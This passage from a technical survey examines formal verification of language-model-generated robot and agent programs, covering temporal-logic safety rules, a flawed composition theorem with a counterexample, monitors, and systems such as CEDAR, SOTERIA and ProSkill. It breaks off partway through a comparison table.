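The printed rule reverses the verdicts in the first two rows. Yang, Ward and colleagues used this rule and two others to choose programs for fine-tuning. If NuSMV checked the rule as printed, they trained the model on programs that do not stop at stop signs when the road is clear.

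The third row is a problem with both versions of the rule. The training tasks include going straight for 10 metres, and a sensible program for that would end with `stop()`. The road may well be clear at that point, and both versions then forbid the stop for one combination of readings. To pass, the program would have to check its surroundings before stopping at its destination. A better rule would distinguish a needless stop from the end of a task, which would require adding another proposition to the interface.

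Designers can easily test a rule before using it by checking it on small programs whose correct verdicts are known. A designer who had tried the printed rule on a program that stops at stop signs would have noticed the mistake immediately.

### Checking the rules against each other

Rules can also contradict each other, in which case no program satisfies them all. VASO checks for this before it checks any plan. It builds a transition system with a state for every combination of the propositions, including actions, and a transition between every pair of states. The model checker then checks whether every trace breaks at least one rule. If so, the rules are inconsistent, and the language model has to revise the skill's local rule. Otherwise, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a trace that satisfies all the rules.

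At first, 89% of the generated skills passed this check, and 97% passed after one revision. Neither percentage gives a whole number of the 20 skills in the evaluation, so the evaluation probably included more than one attempt per skill.

This check misses some conflicts. The rules G(pedestrian → X stop) and G(pedestrian → X ¬stop) are consistent in VASO's sense because a trace without pedestrians satisfies both, but they conflict whenever a pedestrian appears. Checking a program against the unrestricted environment model would reveal the conflict, since that model always includes a run with a pedestrian, and every program would fail one rule or the other. If every program a language model writes fails one or the other of the same two rules, the designer should suspect that the rules conflict.

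Consistent rules can also be wrong. One of VASO's local rules for the wheeled robot is F obstacle_observed → turn_left | turn_right, where the vertical bar means "or". It was probably meant to make the robot turn after seeing an obstacle. But nothing on the right of the arrow refers to a later step, so the rule requires the robot to turn at the first step of the run if it will ever see an obstacle. With the unrestricted model, an obstacle can always appear later, so only a program that begins with a turn would pass. The rule G(obstacle_observed → F(turn_left | turn_right)) would be closer to the apparent aim.

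### Generating formulas from written requirements

In industry, rules often start as ordinary sentences in a requirements document. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents AeroReq2LTL, a system that turns such sentences into formulas of linear temporal logic. On 79 requirements from real spacecraft control systems, it reached 85% precision and 88% recall. If these terms have their usual meanings, about one in seven of the specifications it produced was wrong, and it missed about one in eight of those it should have produced.

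The system first reads the requirements and the tables that describe the software's signals. From these tables and with help from experts, it builds a dictionary that links technical phrases to program variables. For example, "sun" and "sunlight" both refer to the variable `flagSP`. A language model then rewrites each requirement in a fixed template, with slots for the operating mode, condition, component, timing and action. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, translate the completed template into a formula.

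The dictionary serves much the same purpose as a robot's labelling map. Ma and colleagues found that without the dictionary, a language model tends to split a long technical expression into several propositions that mean nothing on their own. The model also often leaves out the "next" operator, X, or fails to put an earlier operating mode on the left of the implication arrow.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that X can be unpredictable in systems without a common clock, but they consider it safe in spacecraft control software that runs on a strict schedule. In their example, the control cycle lasts 128 milliseconds, so "next" always means 128 milliseconds later. A step in a robot program is a function call, which might take a few milliseconds or several minutes, so the same formula sets no limit on how long the robot takes to react.

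Errors in the dictionary carry over into the formulas. One requirement applies when a spacecraft has rotated slowly for 44.8 seconds without interruption. The paper translates this condition as `dwCount > 44.8s` in its text but as `dwCount <= 44.8s` in an illustration. The second version would be true before the 44.8 seconds have passed, when it should still be false, but a tool that checks only syntax would accept either version.

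*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 34 articles, similarly found that language models are generally good at producing and repairing the syntax of formal models but struggle to get the meaning right, so many of the methods it covers have a person check the results. A person checking a safety rule needs to know what the sentence was meant to forbid and how the product divides time into steps.

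## Joining verified programs into longer ones

A delivery route might consist of going straight, turning left, going straight again and making a U-turn. A designer could verify a short program for each maneuver and join the programs as needed, instead of having a language model write one long program for the whole route.

Checking the long program does not necessarily take much computation. When programs run one after another, their state counts add instead of multiplying, so ten programs with 8 product states each give about 80 states. Checking each program once and reusing the result would save more work, because ten programs can form 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences of five, and a user may ask for a new one at any moment. If checking each program separately were enough, ten checks would cover every sequence.

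### The composition theorem

Yang, Ward and colleagues offer a theorem for joining verified programs. It uses two product automata, 𝒫₁ and 𝒫₂, each of which combines a program with the environment model. Their *joint automaton* keeps all the states and transitions of both and starts where 𝒫₁ starts. It adds a set T\* of transitions (q, q′), each from a state q of 𝒫₁ to a start state q′ of 𝒫₂. For the second program to run after the first, T\* would connect the end of the first to the start of the second.

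According to the theorem, the joint automaton satisfies a safety property under two assumptions:

1. 𝒫₁ and 𝒫₂ each satisfy the property.
2. Take any finite sequence of labels ψ that is not a bad prefix, and any transition (q, q′) in T\*. Adding the labels of q and q′ to the end of ψ does not produce a bad prefix either.

The second assumption concerns the seam between the programs, so we can call it the seam assumption. The proof is by contradiction:

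1. Suppose the joint automaton breaks the rule. One of its traces then begins with a bad prefix.
2. Divide that trace into the history in 𝒫₁, the two labels at the seam, and the continuation in 𝒫₂.
3. The history contains no bad prefix, because 𝒫₁ satisfies the rule.
4. By the seam assumption, the history followed by the two seam labels contains no bad prefix.
5. The continuation contains no bad prefix, because 𝒫₂ satisfies the rule.
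6. The whole trace therefore has no bad prefix, which contradicts step 1.

Yang, Ward and colleagues join more than two programs by induction. They treat the joint automaton as a single automaton and join the next program to it.

In November 2025, Yang, Ward and colleagues revised the abstract, which now says that "any arbitrary combination of the verified programs" satisfies the safety specifications, without mentioning a seam assumption. It also describes a new use for the theorem, saying that the language model only has to learn to write safe components, which halves training time compared with training on full programs. But a simple counterexample shows that the claim about arbitrary combinations does not hold for all safety specifications.

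### Two programs that pass separately and fail together

Take the rule that the robot may publish a velocity command at most once:

G(publish velocity → X G ¬publish velocity).

This is a safety property, and its bad prefixes are the finite sequences that contain two or more velocity commands. The rule is artificial for a driving robot, but similar rules make sense for other actions. A robot dog might have to signal only once, or an indoor robot might have to avoid asking for the same backpack twice.

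Program B from the earlier sections waits until no pedestrian is in view and then publishes one velocity command. Program D is the same, except that its command turns the robot. Each publishes at most once, so each passes verification.

Now join the end of B to the start of D. Neither state has an action in its label. If a sequence contains at most one velocity command, it still does after we add two labels without one, so the seam assumption holds. Both assumptions of the theorem are therefore true. But if the road is clear, the joined program produces the trace

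{ }{publish velocity}{ }{ }{publish velocity}...

and breaks the rule at the fifth step.

The mistake is in step 6 of the proof. Step 5 shows that D's part of the trace is harmless if nothing came before it, but in the joined run, B has already used the one permitted command. Two parts of a trace that are each harmless alone can be harmful when joined, and the seam assumption doesn't prevent this because it covers only the first step of the second program.

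The same thing can happen with a rule that covers only a few steps, such as one that forbids the robot from driving during the three steps after a stop. A program consisting only of `stop()` passes, and so does one consisting only of `velocity_publisher()`. If the first program's end state and the second program's start state both have empty labels, the joined run is { }{stop}{ }{ }{publish velocity}, and the robot drives on the third step after the stop. The seam assumption holds here too, since adding two empty labels never breaks this rule.

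### Where the seam assumption is too strict

The seam assumption also rules out some safe combinations, because it covers every harmless history, including those that the first program can't produce.

For example, take the pedestrian rule, G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity), and join B's publish state directly to the start of D. The history {pedestrian} doesn't break the rule by itself, but adding B's publish label and then D's start label gives {pedestrian}{publish velocity}{ }, which is a bad prefix, so the assumption fails. The joined program is still safe, because B never enters its publish state in the step after a pedestrian was in view.

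In this case, the designer could avoid the problem by joining the programs at B's end state. That isn't enough for the version of the theorem that covers several programs, which requires the seam assumption to hold for every state of one program and every start state of another, even if the programs are never joined there. Read literally, this condition fails for the pedestrian rule whenever the set contains at least two programs and one of them can drive.

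A more sensible condition would consider only the histories that lead the first program to the point where the two programs join. This would remove the false alarm, but B and D would still break the at-most-once rule.

### Rules that need only two steps

The theorem's conclusion does hold for an important group of rules, those whose violations are always visible in two consecutive steps, such as G(a → X ¬b). Such a rule amounts to a list of forbidden pairs of consecutive labels, and a trace breaks the rule exactly when it contains one of those pairs.

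Any two consecutive labels in a joined run both come from the first program, both come from the second, or one comes from each, at the seam. Each program's check rules out forbidden pairs within its own part. The second program's check applies because its part begins in one of that program's start states. The designer therefore only has to check the pairs of labels at the seam, regardless of what came earlier.

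All seven rules that Yang, Ward and colleagues use are simple enough for this argument. Six of them need two steps: the pedestrian rule, a matching rule for cars, the stop-sign rule, and the robot dog's three rules. The backpack rule, as printed, needs only one.

The six two-step rules also pass the seam check automatically. Each forbids an action at the second step, but Exe2FSA puts a start state with no action before every program, so the forbidden action can't appear right after the seam.

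But that start state doesn't correspond to anything in the Python program. When one program finishes, Python goes straight to the first call of the next. The six rules are still safe because the part before the arrow contains only sensed propositions. The start state allows every combination of these, so it can represent the readings at the last step of the previous program. A program that drives without checking for pedestrians fails verification by itself, so it is never available for joining.

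This no longer works if the rule has an action before the arrow. For example, G(stop → X ¬publish velocity) forbids driving at the step right after a stop. In the joint automaton for the same two one-line programs, empty steps separate the stop from the velocity command, so the rule appears to hold. But the real program calls `stop()` and then `velocity_publisher()` with nothing in between, which violates the rule. For such rules, the designer should leave out the empty steps and compare the last call of one program with the first call of the next.

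A rule that covers k consecutive steps requires checking every stretch of k labels that crosses from one program into the next. If some programs are very short, one stretch may include parts of three or more programs. Keeping track of the history with a monitor is then easier.

### Carrying a monitor across the seam

A monitor is a deterministic automaton that reads the labels one at a time and enters a permanent failure state when the trace breaks the rule. Its current state contains everything about the past that matters for the rule. The at-most-once rule needs three states: none (no velocity command so far), one (one command so far) and failure.

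Rules about the next step need equally few states. In the lecture slides *Unit-4*, Srivathsan (2015) draws a three-state automaton for the rule that if p₁ is true now, p₂ must be true at the next step. The pedestrian rule has the same form, with "pedestrian" as p₁ and "the robot does not publish a velocity command" as p₂. Its monitor has to store only whether a pedestrian was in view at the last step.

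A finite monitor exists if the bad prefixes form a regular language, meaning that some finite automaton recognizes them. Kfoury's *regular safety properties* explains that checking the rule then means checking whether the system and the automaton together can reach a particular kind of state. Every safety rule written in linear temporal logic has such an automaton, but some other safety properties do not. For example, a rule that a robot must never hand out more parcels than it has collected needs a counter with no upper limit.

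To repair the theorem, the designer chooses a set H of monitor states in which one program may hand over to the next. H includes the monitor's initial state and excludes failure. For every program and every state in H, the model checker then has to confirm two conditions:

1. If the program starts with the monitor in that state, the monitor never enters failure while the program runs.
2. If the program ends, the monitor is in a state that belongs to H.

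Programs that meet these conditions can be run in any order, and repeated any number of times, without violating the rule. The first program starts with the monitor in its initial state, which belongs to H. If a program starts with the monitor in H, then by condition 1 no violation occurs during that program, and by condition 2 the next program also starts with the monitor in H. By induction, no violation occurs during any program in the sequence. Since any violation of a safety rule occurs after finitely many steps, it would have to occur during one of these programs, so the whole sequence obeys the rule.

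The monitor already contains the relevant history, so it replaces the artificial start state. The check should therefore begin at the program's first real step, and the monitor should read only the labels of real steps. The environment can still start in any of its states.

For the at-most-once rule, a designer could add these lines to the NuSMV model of program B:

```
VAR
    monitor : {none, one, failure};
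INIT
    monitor in {none, one}
ASSIGN
    next(monitor) := case
        state = publish & monitor = none : one;
        state = publish                  : failure;
        TRUE                             : monitor;
    esac;
INVARSPEC
    monitor != failure
INVARSPEC
    state = end -> monitor in {none, one}
```

Here H is {none, one}. The last two statements express the two conditions, and NuSMV checks that each is true in every reachable state. Program B violates the condition that the monitor never enters failure, because it can start with the monitor in "one" and then publish again. With H = {none}, B meets that condition but ends with the monitor in "one", which is outside H. No choice of H works, so B correctly fails the repaired condition for programs that can run any number of times in any order.

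The pedestrian rule gives a better result. H has to include the state in which a pedestrian was just in view, because no program can prevent someone from appearing during the last velocity command. Program B also passes verification when it starts from that state, because it checks for pedestrians before it drives.

### Using the monitor for one particular sequence

A single set H for all programs can be more than a designer needs. A route with exactly one velocity command obeys the at-most-once rule, but H would have to allow B in every position. The designer can instead record how each program changes the monitor:

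| Program | Monitor starts in "none" | Monitor starts in "one" |
|---|---|---|
| B | ends in "one" | can fail |
| D | ends in "one" | can fail |
| `stop()` only | ends in "none" | ends in "one" |

To check a sequence, the designer looks up each program in turn. In the sequence stop, B, stop, the monitor goes from "none" to "none", then to "one", and stays there, so the sequence is safe. In B, stop, D, the monitor is in "one" when D starts, so the sequence can fail. If a program can end in several monitor states, the next program has to be safe when started in each of them.

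With ten programs and two monitor states other than failure, filling in the table takes 20 checks. Checking any of the 100,000 possible five-program sequences then takes only five lookups. The number of monitor states can grow very quickly with the length of a formula, but the rules in these demonstrations need only two or three.

Each row of the table works as a simple contract for a program. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2016) use contracts to combine verified components of systems that involve software and physical motion, but warn that results for components don't always carry over to the whole system. Combining programs that run at the same time is harder still, because each component is then part of the others' environment, as Abadi and Lamport point out in *Composing Specifications*.

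### Data that crosses the seam

All these arguments assume that a program behaves the same way in a sequence as it did when it was checked alone. Yang, Ward and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of a composed plan, whose function calls are those of one program followed by those of the next. Ordinary Python code can break the assumption if the programs share variables.

One example is `answered_yes()`, the function suggested earlier for reporting a stored reply. A program that begins by calling it may pass when checked alone, because no reply has been stored yet, but act on an old "Yes" when it runs after another program.

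A designer can prevent much of this by putting each program in its own Python function, so that its variables disappear when it ends. A `return` then ends only that program, not the whole sequence. The check should treat any value that has to remain available between programs, such as a stored reply, as unknown when a program starts.

### The composed driving run

Yang, Ward and colleagues also tested composed plans on the outdoor robot. They generated and verified programs for basic maneuvers, including going straight, turning left or right, and making a U-turn, then joined them into a program for a longer driving task and ran it. The paper shows one such run in pictures, and the robot obeyed the safety specification throughout.

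The run shows that a real robot can carry out a sequence of separately generated programs. It doesn't support the general claim about arbitrary combinations, because the robot's pedestrian rule is a two-step rule, and joining verified programs is safe under such rules anyway. A more informative experiment would use a rule that depends on earlier programs, such as a limit on the total number of velocity commands.

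## Choosing a different formal representation

So far, the language model has written ordinary Python, and a translator such as Exe2FSA has extracted an automaton from it. The translation can leave out some of the program's possible runs, and it needs special treatment for variables, arithmetic and crashes. A designer can avoid much of this by replacing free-form code with a representation that a verification tool can read directly. The designer must still link its symbols to the system's functions, and usually gives up some of what Python can express.

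### Learning an automaton from yes-or-no answers

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) replaces the program with a deterministic finite automaton, in which the current state and input symbol determine the next state. Its agents play the video game Minecraft. A skill's automaton accepts the traces that complete a task, such as getting a diamond, while a constraint's automaton accepts those that obey an instruction, such as "sleep at night".

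CEDAR connects its automata to the game through an inventory of 1,429 symbols, each with working code behind it. The symbols are 16 actions (such as mining), 1,404 objects and 9 predicates about the state of the game (such as whether it is night). For each instruction, CEDAR retrieves symbols whose descriptions match, and a language model prunes them to a small alphabet. The model can only choose from the inventory, so it can't invent a symbol, but it can omit one that matters. Without the symbol for night, for example, no automaton can express the sleep rule, and nothing reveals the omission if the agent's run still looks successful.

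CEDAR then builds the automaton by querying the language model about whether particular traces fit the instruction. For "sleep at night", the answer should be yes for "night falls, sleep, mine diamond ore" and no for "night falls, mine diamond ore". Two histories can share a state if, for every continuation, adding it to either history gives the same answer.

Some of the model's answers will be wrong, so the learner has to tolerate some disagreement between histories that belong in the same state. If 10% of answers are wrong, two such histories get different answers for a continuation with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, the chance that exactly one of the two answers is wrong. The learner therefore separates two histories only if they disagree on clearly more than 18% of continuations. With 50 continuations and a significance level of 5%, the published formula adds a margin of up to 19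 percentage points, so the histories would have to disagree on at least 19 continuations. This threshold helps prevent scattered mistakes from splitting a state, but it can also merge two states that differ in only one rare case.

Running the automaton corrects some of the remaining errors. The agent follows the shortest path through the automaton to an accepting state. If it gets there without a diamond, the trace becomes a counterexample that overrides the model's answer, and the learner builds a new automaton. To test this step, Chen and colleagues damaged correct skill automata. Simulated runs exposed the damage in 94% of cases on average, but only 49% for emerald ore.

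Constraints are harder to correct this way because the agent can get the diamond while ignoring the instruction to sleep. A person can supply counterexamples instead, and Chen and colleagues list eight for the sleep constraint.

### Combining a skill with a constraint

The advantage of having two automata is that a standard operation, intersection, combines them into one that accepts only the traces both accept. A simplified version of the sleep constraint has these transitions:

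| Constraint state | Night falls | The agent sleeps | The agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | night | day | day |
| night | night | day | rejected |

Suppose night falls just after the agent finds diamond ore. The combined automaton is then in the state (ore found, night). The skill allows mining, but the constraint rejects it, so the agent has to sleep. Sleeping doesn't change the skill's progress, so the agent continues from (ore found, day).

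The learned automata are larger. The diamond skill has 7 states and the constraint has 9, which gives at most 63 combinations, of which the agent can reach 17. To apply the same constraint to a stored Python program, someone would have to rewrite the program or monitor its calls. Intersection doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish. If night falls and the agent has no bed, the combined automaton may have no permitted path left.

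Chen and colleagues compared CEDAR with two code-writing agents, Voyager and CodeAct. The instruction was to craft a diamond pickaxe, keep collecting diamonds and sleep at night. Each code-writing agent ran with and without an assertion that it must sleep at night.

| Method | Found a diamond | Obeyed the constraint | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Voyager with assertion | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
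| CodeAct | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CodeAct with assertion | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CEDAR | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The second row can't be right, because if four of the five runs found a diamond and two obeyed the constraint, at least one did both. Even with that correction, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, six successes in ten runs would split five to one in CEDAR's favor only about 1 time in 42. But five runs are too few to estimate CEDAR's general success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval goes down to 48%.

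It is less clear that automata caused the gap. The code-writing agents checked their assertion only when a program returned control, so a long program could keep working through the night, whereas CEDAR applied its constraint throughout the run. A code-writing agent with a monitor on every function call might have done as well as CEDAR, but the experiment didn't include one. Chen and colleagues also state that the comparisons with code-writing agents used no human counterexamples, which is hard to reconcile with the eight they list for this constraint. If the tested automaton relied on them, CEDAR had human help that the other agents lacked.

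Learning an automaton takes more language-model queries at the start and fewer later. In the task of obtaining a diamond, CEDAR had used 18 queries by the time it collected logs, while Voyager had used 4. By the time they reached the diamond, CEDAR had used 37 and Voyager 75, because CEDAR adapts stored skills by replacing one object with another.

A skill in CEDAR has no variables, and a finite automaton can't count without limit, so a skill that needs three cobblestones requires a ready-made predicate such as `has_3_cobblestone`. Exe2FSA also produces finite automata, but the running program keeps its variables and only the check ignores them.

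The guarantee covers only the learned automata, so if the constraint automaton misrepresents "sleep at night", intersection will still enforce the wrong rule. Chen and colleagues say that their learned constraints are not certified safety specifications, and that a physical robot would also need independently validated sensors and rules, run-time enforcement and fail-safe control.

### Giving every tool a contract

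Many rules concern data as well as the order of actions. For example, an airline's agent has to check the status of the same reservation that it cancels. A finite automaton could express this rule only with separate symbols for each reservation. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) handles such rules for software agents, which act by calling tools such as a booking database.

Soteria connects a plan to its tools through contracts. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method before the call, and promise a confirmation number afterward. Rules about several calls are formulas in first-order logic that can refer to each call's arguments and result. For example, a reservation can be canceled only if no flight in it has been flown:

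- For every call c to `Cancel-Resv`, there is an earlier call d to `No-Flown`, where d.reservation = c.reservation and d.result = true.

Other rules track where a value came from. One requires a refund amount to come from the reservation's record, so the agent can't make up a number.

A language model drafts the contracts and rules from a company's policy documents, then a person checks and completes them. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three domains, which have between 24 and 41 rules.

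For each task, a language model writes a plan in a restricted language that looks like Python. Each state calls at most one tool, and conditions determine which state comes next. He and colleagues give this plan for canceling a reservation, where the airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Look up the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
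| CHECK_AGE | Calculate the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | None | DO_CANCEL if 24 hours or less, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel the reservation | DONE |

Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks the plan, starting with the contracts. For each state, Soteria collects the facts that must be true whenever the plan reaches it. At DO_CANCEL, these are the results guaranteed by the first two tools' contracts and the fact that the booking is at most 24 hours old. Dafny has to prove that these facts imply the precondition of the cancellation tool.

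The next requirement is progress, meaning the plan must be able to reach every state and never get stuck in one. At CHECK_RULES, the number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24, so there is always a next state.

The last check is whether the plan complies with policy. Soteria adds a log of tool calls to the model of the plan, and Dafny checks the log against the rules at each final state. In this plan, the log at DONE contains a cancellation but no call to `No-Flown`. Dafny therefore rejects the plan before any tool runs, and the language model gets an error that identifies the broken rule.

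The model could add a state that calls `No-Flown` after the lookup. To satisfy the rule, the call has to check the right reservation, and the plan has to refuse the cancellation if the answer is "false", because the rule requires the answer "true".

### What the proof contributes to Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and work with files, using four language models. It broke none of the rules with any model. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. In retail, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%.

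With the same model, Soteria completed 18.6% of the file tasks and the unguarded agent completed 30.2%, but the unguarded agent completed only 11.6% without breaking a rule. Soteria costs more to run in conversations because it writes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time and measured the share of airline tasks with no violation:

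| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% | 54% |
| Verification added | 80% | 56% |
| Sub-plans added | 80% | 58% |
| Run-time monitor added | 100% | 100% |

Across the 50 airline tasks, verification by itself prevented violations in three tasks with one model and one task with the other. The monitor prevented the rest by blocking any call that would break a rule. It was needed because some plans had not passed verification when the retries ran out and, more importantly, because a language model carries out the plan and can call tools that are not in it. This second problem does not arise in the 2024 method of Yang, Ward and colleagues, where the robot executes the program that passed the check. A designer who wants to rely on the proof should use Soteria's strict mode, which permits only the calls in the plan.

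The zero violations also depend on the rules. He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added missing ones while they were auditing the results.

A sub-plan is a short plan for a standard procedure, such as a refund, that Soteria verifies once and then treats as a single tool with its own contract. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the limit of eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without them. But the check of the larger plan does not cover the calls inside each sub-plan. A rule that allows only one refund could therefore hold in every sub-plan and fail in the whole plan, which is the same gap as in the composition theorem. The monitor would still block the second refund because it keeps a record of the whole run.

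Soteria is less suitable for a robot near pedestrians for two reasons. It rejects plans with cycles, so it can't represent a robot that keeps checking until the road is clear. Its rules also typically require an earlier check without limiting how long ago it took place. This matters more on a road, where a pedestrian can step out at any moment, than in a reservation system, where a record seldom changes between two calls.

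### Planning first and writing the program afterward

Writing the program can also be the last step. In classical planning, a designer describes each action by its preconditions and effects, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). For example, picking up a burger patty might have the precondition that the gripper is empty, and the effects that the robot holds the patty and the gripper is no longer empty. Given the starting facts and a goal, a symbolic planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and meets every precondition along the way.

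Writing these descriptions by hand is tedious. *Translating Natural Language to Visually Grounded Verifiable Plans*, a thesis on household robots, presents NL2PDDL2Prog, which derives them from pictures. A vision-language model compares images from before and after an action and describes what the action does. A language model then infers the whole planning domain and writes the planning problem from a picture of the current scene. A symbolic planner solves the problem, and the system turns the solution into a Python program. The system ties the domain's preconditions and effects to perception functions, so the robot can check before and after each action whether they are true.

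If the planner works correctly, the plan reaches the goal in the world that the domain describes, so an error in the domain can make the plan fail in the real world. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning. Those translations were made without images, but images also leave out information. Images from before and after opening a drawer show that it opened, but not that it had to be unlocked, because one successful attempt can't reveal which starting conditions were necessary. The thesis finds that vision-language models often have trouble with attributes that aren't visible.

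The resulting program follows a fixed sequence. This suits a kitchen counter where only the robot moves things, and in the thesis's demonstration a robot arm makes a burger from artificial food. It suits the backpack rule less well, since a person can leave after the planner has finished. The perception functions could detect this during the run, but the plan has no branch for it.

The thesis also describes Cook2LTL, which translates a recipe into a temporal-logic formula. A synthesis tool can then generate a controller that satisfies the formula by construction, so the main risk is that the formula doesn't match the recipe.

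### Checking a mission against a second reading of the request

*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) is for farmers who want to give a robot instructions in ordinary English. It has two language models interpret each request separately, to guard against misreading it.

One language model writes the mission as a structured XML file. A schema lists the robot's actions and their parameters, so a standard syntax check rejects a mission that uses anything else. A converter then translates the mission into Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. To move from orchards to vegetable fields, Zuzuárregui and Carpin mainly had to extend the schema from five actions to nine.

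The other model writes a temporal-logic formula from the same request, without seeing the mission. One request is to go to the northernmost tree and measure the temperature, then take a CO₂ reading if it is below 30°C and a thermal picture if not. With shorter names, the formula is:

move ∧ X(measure ∧ X((cold ∧ X CO₂) ∨ (¬cold ∧ X picture)))

A tool generates sample traces that satisfy the formula, and a third model, from a different company, judges whether they match the request. If this model rejects the traces, the second model writes a new formula. Otherwise, SPIN checks the mission against the formula, and a mission that violates it goes back for another attempt.

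The system attempted each of 14 requests five times. The published results add up to 63 successes in 70 attempts, including all 20 attempts at requests from farmers. The models' outputs disagreed or SPIN found a violation 16 times, and the system resolved 10 of these conflicts by itself. In one case, the request for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other" was ambiguous. The third model rejected the interpretation in the formula, and the second model corrected it.

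A wrong mission can still pass if the first two models misread the request in the same way, which is plausible because both were the same version of Claude. The third model is given only a sample of the traces that the formula allows, and that sample might not include one that reveals the mistake.

The formulas can require the robot to take a reading, but they also can't express safety rules, such as one forbidding it to leave the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin restrict them to *co-safe* formulas, which a finite trace can satisfy no matter what follows. This allows the third model to be shown complete example runs, but it excludes the operator G ("always").

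For example, one farmer asked for a row of seeds 300 feet long, but his field measures about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have to leave the field to finish the row. This appears to be the request that succeeded in all five attempts. The mission matched what the farmer had asked for, and nobody had specified a rule about the boundary. A designer could add one by hand, since SPIN can check rules with G, but the model of the mission would then have to track the robot's position.

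### Behavior trees

The farm missions have the structure of a behavior tree, a format that roboticists already use widely. A behavior tree runs again from the top at regular intervals, called ticks. For the pedestrian example, it could look like this:

```
selector
    sequence
        pedestrian in view?
        stop
    drive
```

A sequence runs its parts in order until one fails, and a selector tries its parts in order until one doesn't fail. If a pedestrian is in view, the robot stops, and the tick ends. If not, the sequence fails and the robot drives. The tree needs no loop to wait for a clear road, because it checks again at the next tick. But the robot will also drive again at the next tick, so a task with steps that should happen only once needs variables to record what the robot has already done.

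BehaVerify (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that checks such trees. The user describes the tree, its variables and how the surroundings can change. BehaVerify translates this description for the model checker nuXmv, and can also use it to generate a Python program that runs on robots. Besides linear temporal logic, it accepts computation tree logic, which can express that something always remains possible, such as a drone getting home.

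BehaVerify's variables can hold whole numbers within fixed limits, so they can represent more detail than a list of true-or-false propositions. In the main example, a drone flies toward a goal on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The positions of the drone and the goal alone have 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations.

BehaVerify saves work by treating a whole tick as one transition. A direct translation would have a transition for each visit to a node, so a tree with 100 nodes could need more than 100 transitions per tick. In a short run of the drone example, BehaVerify uses 2 transitions instead of 15.

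In BehaVerify's model, the surroundings can change only between ticks. A reading and the action it triggers therefore belong to the same tick, as in the 2023 definition of the product. This means the pedestrian rule for the tree above doesn't need the X operator. In practice, a tick takes time, so a proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who appears during one.

Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a drone's behavior tree from another verification project and found that it could violate a rule about battery priority. Nobody had reported this problem before. The tree has more than 30 nodes, so a person could easily miss such a mistake.

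A language model can write behavior trees too. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), a coding agent queries the robot's software for the skills, parameters and node types it supports. The agent then writes a tree, and the software rejects any tree that contains anything else. Nearly all the trees passed this check in tests with 110 simulated tasks and 14 tasks on a wheeled robot.

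Salfity and colleagues call the robot's list a contract, but their check covers only the tree's syntax, skills, parameters and node types. A tree that drives whenever a pedestrian is in view would pass. To check a tree's behavior, someone could translate it into BehaVerify's language and add a model of what each skill does. Translating a tree should be easier than translating Python because few node types are permitted.

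### Running the model that was checked

In most of these methods, the model checker examines something other than what the robot runs. *Proskill* (Ingrand, 2024) closes much of this gap by running the formal model itself on the robot.

ProSkill is a small language for robot skills. Its basic skills are linked to commands written in C or C++. For example, a drone's `takeoff` skill requires the drone to be on the ground and not moving, with a good battery and a valid estimate of its position. The battery must not become critical during takeoff. The skill's definition also includes how long takeoff lasts, between one and three seconds, and the ways it can succeed or fail. Larger skills combine basic ones using conditions, loops, waiting times and parallel branches.

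A translator turns the skills into a formal language called Fiacre. One set of tools checks the Fiacre model, and another runs it on the drone at 100 steps per second. If the translator mistranslates an instruction, the model checker will have examined the same unintended behavior that the drone carries out. With Exe2FSA, the same mistake would affect only the automaton, so the robot could do something that nobody had checked.

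The two versions of the model differ in how they represent the drone's actions. The version for model checking replaces the call to the takeoff command with a choice among all the outcomes that the skill lists. The proof therefore doesn't cover a takeoff that lasts four seconds, although the running model would report an error in that case.

ProSkill can check time limits because its models include durations. A designer could require the drone to start landing within one second if its battery becomes critical in flight, a limit that X can't express when steps vary in length. In Ingrand's test, the check showed that a survey mission could exceed its 120-second limit because the program waits indefinitely for a valid position.

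Exploring the model for this check took 112 hours and produced more than 23 billion transitions, even though the mission needs only six basic skills, one larger skill and a battery monitor. A check this long may be acceptable for a mission that engineers will use for years, but not for a program that a language model has just written for a waiting user. Ingrand wrote the skills by hand. A language model could also write them, though it has probably seen far less ProSkill than Python.

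### Comparing the representations

The choice of representation depends first on what the safety rules refer to, because a representation that leaves out the relevant data or timing can't be used to prove that a program follows them. It also depends on how often the programs change, since some checks are too slow to repeat for every request.

| Representation | Link to functions | Properties checked | Data handled | Main weakness | When to choose it |
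|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program automaton (Exe2FSA) | Labelling map for function calls | Temporal-logic rules about the order of calls and readings | True-or-false readings | The translation can leave out runs | Short Python programs that change often |
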